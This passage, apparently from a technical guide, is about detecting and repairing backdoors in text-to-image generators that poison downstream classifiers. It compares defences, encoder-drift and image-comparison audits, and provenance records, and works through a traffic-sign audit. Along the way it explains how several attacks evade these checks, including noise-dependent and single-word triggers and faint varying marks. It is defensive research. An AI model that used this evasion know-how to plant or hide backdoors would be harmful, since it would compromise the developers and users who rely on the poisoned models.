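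Even a 15% false-alarm rate is high when triggers are rare. If 27 of 1,000 prompts triggered the backdoor, BlackMirror would correctly flag about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 147 others, so only about one warning in seven would be right. Someone could still look through those 173 images in a few minutes, so BlackMirror might be useful for choosing what to inspect.

Li and colleagues' method may not work at all on the generators that poisoned classifiers in the earlier experiments. In TEMPO-Diffusion, the mark depends on the noise, so new pictures from the same prompt would show it only occasionally and the second step would classify it as harmless. In Lu and colleagues' attack, the class name brings out the trigger. After detecting the requested aeroplane, the method would remove the word "aeroplane" from the prompt, and so remove the trigger too. Eidolon's marked dogs passed as cats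 when BLIP checked them, and another model might make the same mistake. These are predictions from how the method works, since Li and colleagues did not test such generators.

### Repairs that fail across attacks

How well a defence disables a backdoor also varies between attacks. In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues applied two defences to generators that draw a cat instead of a dog when the prompt contains a trigger. One replaces words in the prompt with synonyms. The other, T2IShield, looks for triggers that make the generator attend to the same parts of the picture for every word, then edits the generator so the trigger has no effect. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that produced a cat, and the share of the requested content that GPT-4o found in pictures from ordinary prompts.

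| Attack | Cats, no defence | Cats, synonyms | Cats, T2IShield | Content correct, no defence | Content correct, T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% | 0% | 83.9% | 0% |
| PaaS (one new word) | 88.7% | 40.0% | 0% | 84.3% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |

Synonyms weakened two backdoors and strengthened the other two. T2IShield removed all four, but its content scores of exactly zero suggest that the repaired generators no longer made usable pictures or that the evaluation was faulty. The telltale attention pattern was clear for an attack that produces one fixed picture but absent for EvilEdit, which replaces only one object.

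Repairs for noise triggers also had mixed results, with ELIJAH disabling BadDiffusion but having no effect on the attack with an invisible trigger. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence with good published results will work on an unknown backdoor.

How well a generator follows ordinary prompts is a poor guide to its backdoor, just as clean accuracy is for a classifier. Without a defence, the content scores lie within about one percentage point of each other, while the backdoors' success rates range from 40.3% to 96.8%.

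### Comparing the generator with a trusted original

Many downloadable generators are altered versions of a public model such as Stable Diffusion. If the developer can get the original from a trusted source, direct comparison becomes possible. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, compared text encoders, the part of the generator that turns a prompt into numbers. For a prompt x, they measured

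drift = 1 − cos(f_original(x), f_suspect(x))

Here f is the encoder's output, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two outputs. The drift is zero when the outputs point in the same direction.

In the main experiment, a trigger character made Stable Diffusion draw in black and white. Chen and Zhu wrote 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures without using the trigger, and 120 that mentioned no style. Average drift was 9.43 times as large for the first group. For example, the altered generator drew a cat in colour when asked for a black-and-white photo of one. For a trigger that blurred the picture, the drift ratio was 3.17.

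The test was much weaker for objects. When the trigger produced a dog, drift for prompts about dogs was only 1.50 times that for other prompts, and the pictures matched their prompts about as well as before (p = 0.83). This weakness matters to developers because training images for classifiers mostly show objects. Attacks that change only the representation of one new word also had little effect on other prompts.

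Chen and Zhu argue that earlier studies overlooked the damage because they averaged over general prompts, few of which concern the attacker's target. The same dilution affects FID when one class in ten is poisoned. An auditor doesn't know the target, but one who is building a classifier has a short list of class names and can measure how far the encoder has drifted for each. This check misses attacks that change only the part of the model that generates the image, and legitimate fine-tuning of the encoder also causes drift.

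A more general check is to give both generators the same prompt and starting noise and compare the two pictures. Lin and colleagues did this with ordinary prompts and measured the difference with LPIPS, a score based on a neural network's features that is zero for identical pictures. For four attacks that replaced an object, the score was between 0.17 and 0.59. For the fifth, the PaaS attack in the table above, it was 0.0055, although the trigger worked 88.7% of the time. That attack had added one new word, which the ordinary prompts didn't use. An audit should therefore use the prompts and noise that produced the training pictures. If the mark depends on the request, it should then appear in only one picture of each pair.

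### Training a second classifier

The developer can also train a reference classifier using only photographs from a trusted source. This classifier has two uses, although comparing its clean accuracy with the main classifier's would reveal little, for the reasons given earlier.

The first is to check the labels of the generated pictures. If a picture requested as a stop sign shows a yield sign, the reference classifier should label it differently. It will also label some clean pictures differently. In Aiken and colleagues' tests on CALISA, a classifier trained on clean generated images did this for 3.25% of other generated images. At that rate, the reference classifier would flag about 1,300 of 40,000 pictures for someone to look through, along with most of the 27 marked ones. The check can't find clean-label poison, and Eidolon's success against BLIP shows that an attacker can sometimes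 get wrongly labeled pictures past it too.

The second use is to confirm a suspicion. Once someone has found a possible mark, the developer can paste it onto trusted photographs from other classes and run both classifiers on them to measure the attack success rate (ASR). Even with the weakest backdoor that Aiken and colleagues trained, which had an ASR of 17.62%, a classifier would assign about nine of 50 marked photographs to the attacker's class, compared with about one for a clean classifier.

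A computer could run the same test before anyone has found a mark. It would cut pieces from the generated pictures, paste them onto photographs, and look for pieces that change the main classifier's answer but not the reference classifier's. With 110 pictures from each of 40 classes, nine pieces per picture and 50 photographs, each classifier would have to label about two million pictures, which one graphics processor could do in well under a day. None of the experiments described so far tried this search. It could find only marks that fit inside one of the pieces, and it needs a reference classifier good enough to recognise the photographs, which a developer who used generated pictures because they lacked photographs may not have.

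The developer can also search the finished classifier for a trigger with Neural Cleanse, or prune the classifier as a precaution in case the trigger is a faint pattern across the whole picture.

### Provenance and official guidance

Many of these tests need information that is easy to record during generation but hard to recover later. The developer should keep the generator file and its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Recording who trained the generator and on what data also helps, as does saving each picture's prompt, random seed, sampler, number of steps and guidance weight. An auditor can then use these records to regenerate a suspicious picture exactly or produce its counterpart from the original model.

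In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. The agencies advise organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, verify files with checksums or hashes, and authenticate trusted changes with digital signatures. The same year, the US standards agency NIST updated its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies backdoors as a separate kind of poisoning. The defences it lists against them include cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, and inspecting or repairing the model.

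A valid signature shows who published a generator and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the publisher is honest. The attacker in TEMPO-Diffusion trains and uploads the generator, and could also sign it. An honest publisher could sign a generator without knowing that its training photographs had been poisoned, as they were in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Signatures are most useful against someone who alters a well-known generator and passes it off as the original. They also make it easier to trace and withdraw a bad file.

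### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has downloaded a traffic-sign generator from an unknown publisher and used it to make 1,000 pictures for each of 40 classes. The developer also has 100 trusted photographs for each class, and uses half to train a reference classifier and half for testing. Nobody has published a clean version of the generator to compare it with directly.

The developer looks at 110 random pictures from each class. If 27 of the 1,000 "stop sign" pictures have a magenta square, the sample should include about three of them. In the sample, the developer finds a picture labelled "stop sign" that shows a yield sign with a magenta square in the middle. The developer then writes a short program to search all 40,000 pictures for magenta squares. It finds 27 pictures with the square, all labelled "stop sign".

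This looks deliberate, but a defect in the generator could also cause it. The developer therefore trains a classifier on the generated pictures and pastes the square onto the 1,950 test photographs of other signs. If the new classifier labels nearly all of them as stop signs and the reference classifier labels only about 2% that way, training on the generated pictures has created a working backdoor. The safest response is to discard everything from this generator. Deleting the 27 pictures would remove the known mark, but an attacker who planted a bright square may also have planted a fainter mark.

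Suppose the 4,400 pictures look normal. If the generator had put a visible mark in at least 2.7% of the pictures in a class, the developer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one. The developer could easily miss rarer marks. If ten of the 1,000 pictures in a class were marked, a sample of 110 would include none of them about a third of the time. Inspecting all 40,000 pictures would remove this sampling error, but a tired inspector could still overlook a few marks.

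The developer could then average the images in each class, check their frequencies, and compare the labels with the reference classifier's predictions. If these tests also found nothing, the data would be unlikely to contain a fixed pattern in a large share of a class or many obviously wrong labels. A faint trigger that varies from picture to picture, on correctly labelled signs, could still pass every test. The attack by Xiang and colleagues comes close to this description, and its average attack success rate was about 72%.

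A clean result also wouldn't show that the generator has no backdoor. It might still respond to a word the developer never typed or to noise the computer never drew. That matters little for a classifier trained on these 40,000 pictures, but a new batch made with different prompts, another sampler or stronger guidance could contain a mark that the first one didn't, so the developer would need to inspect it separately.
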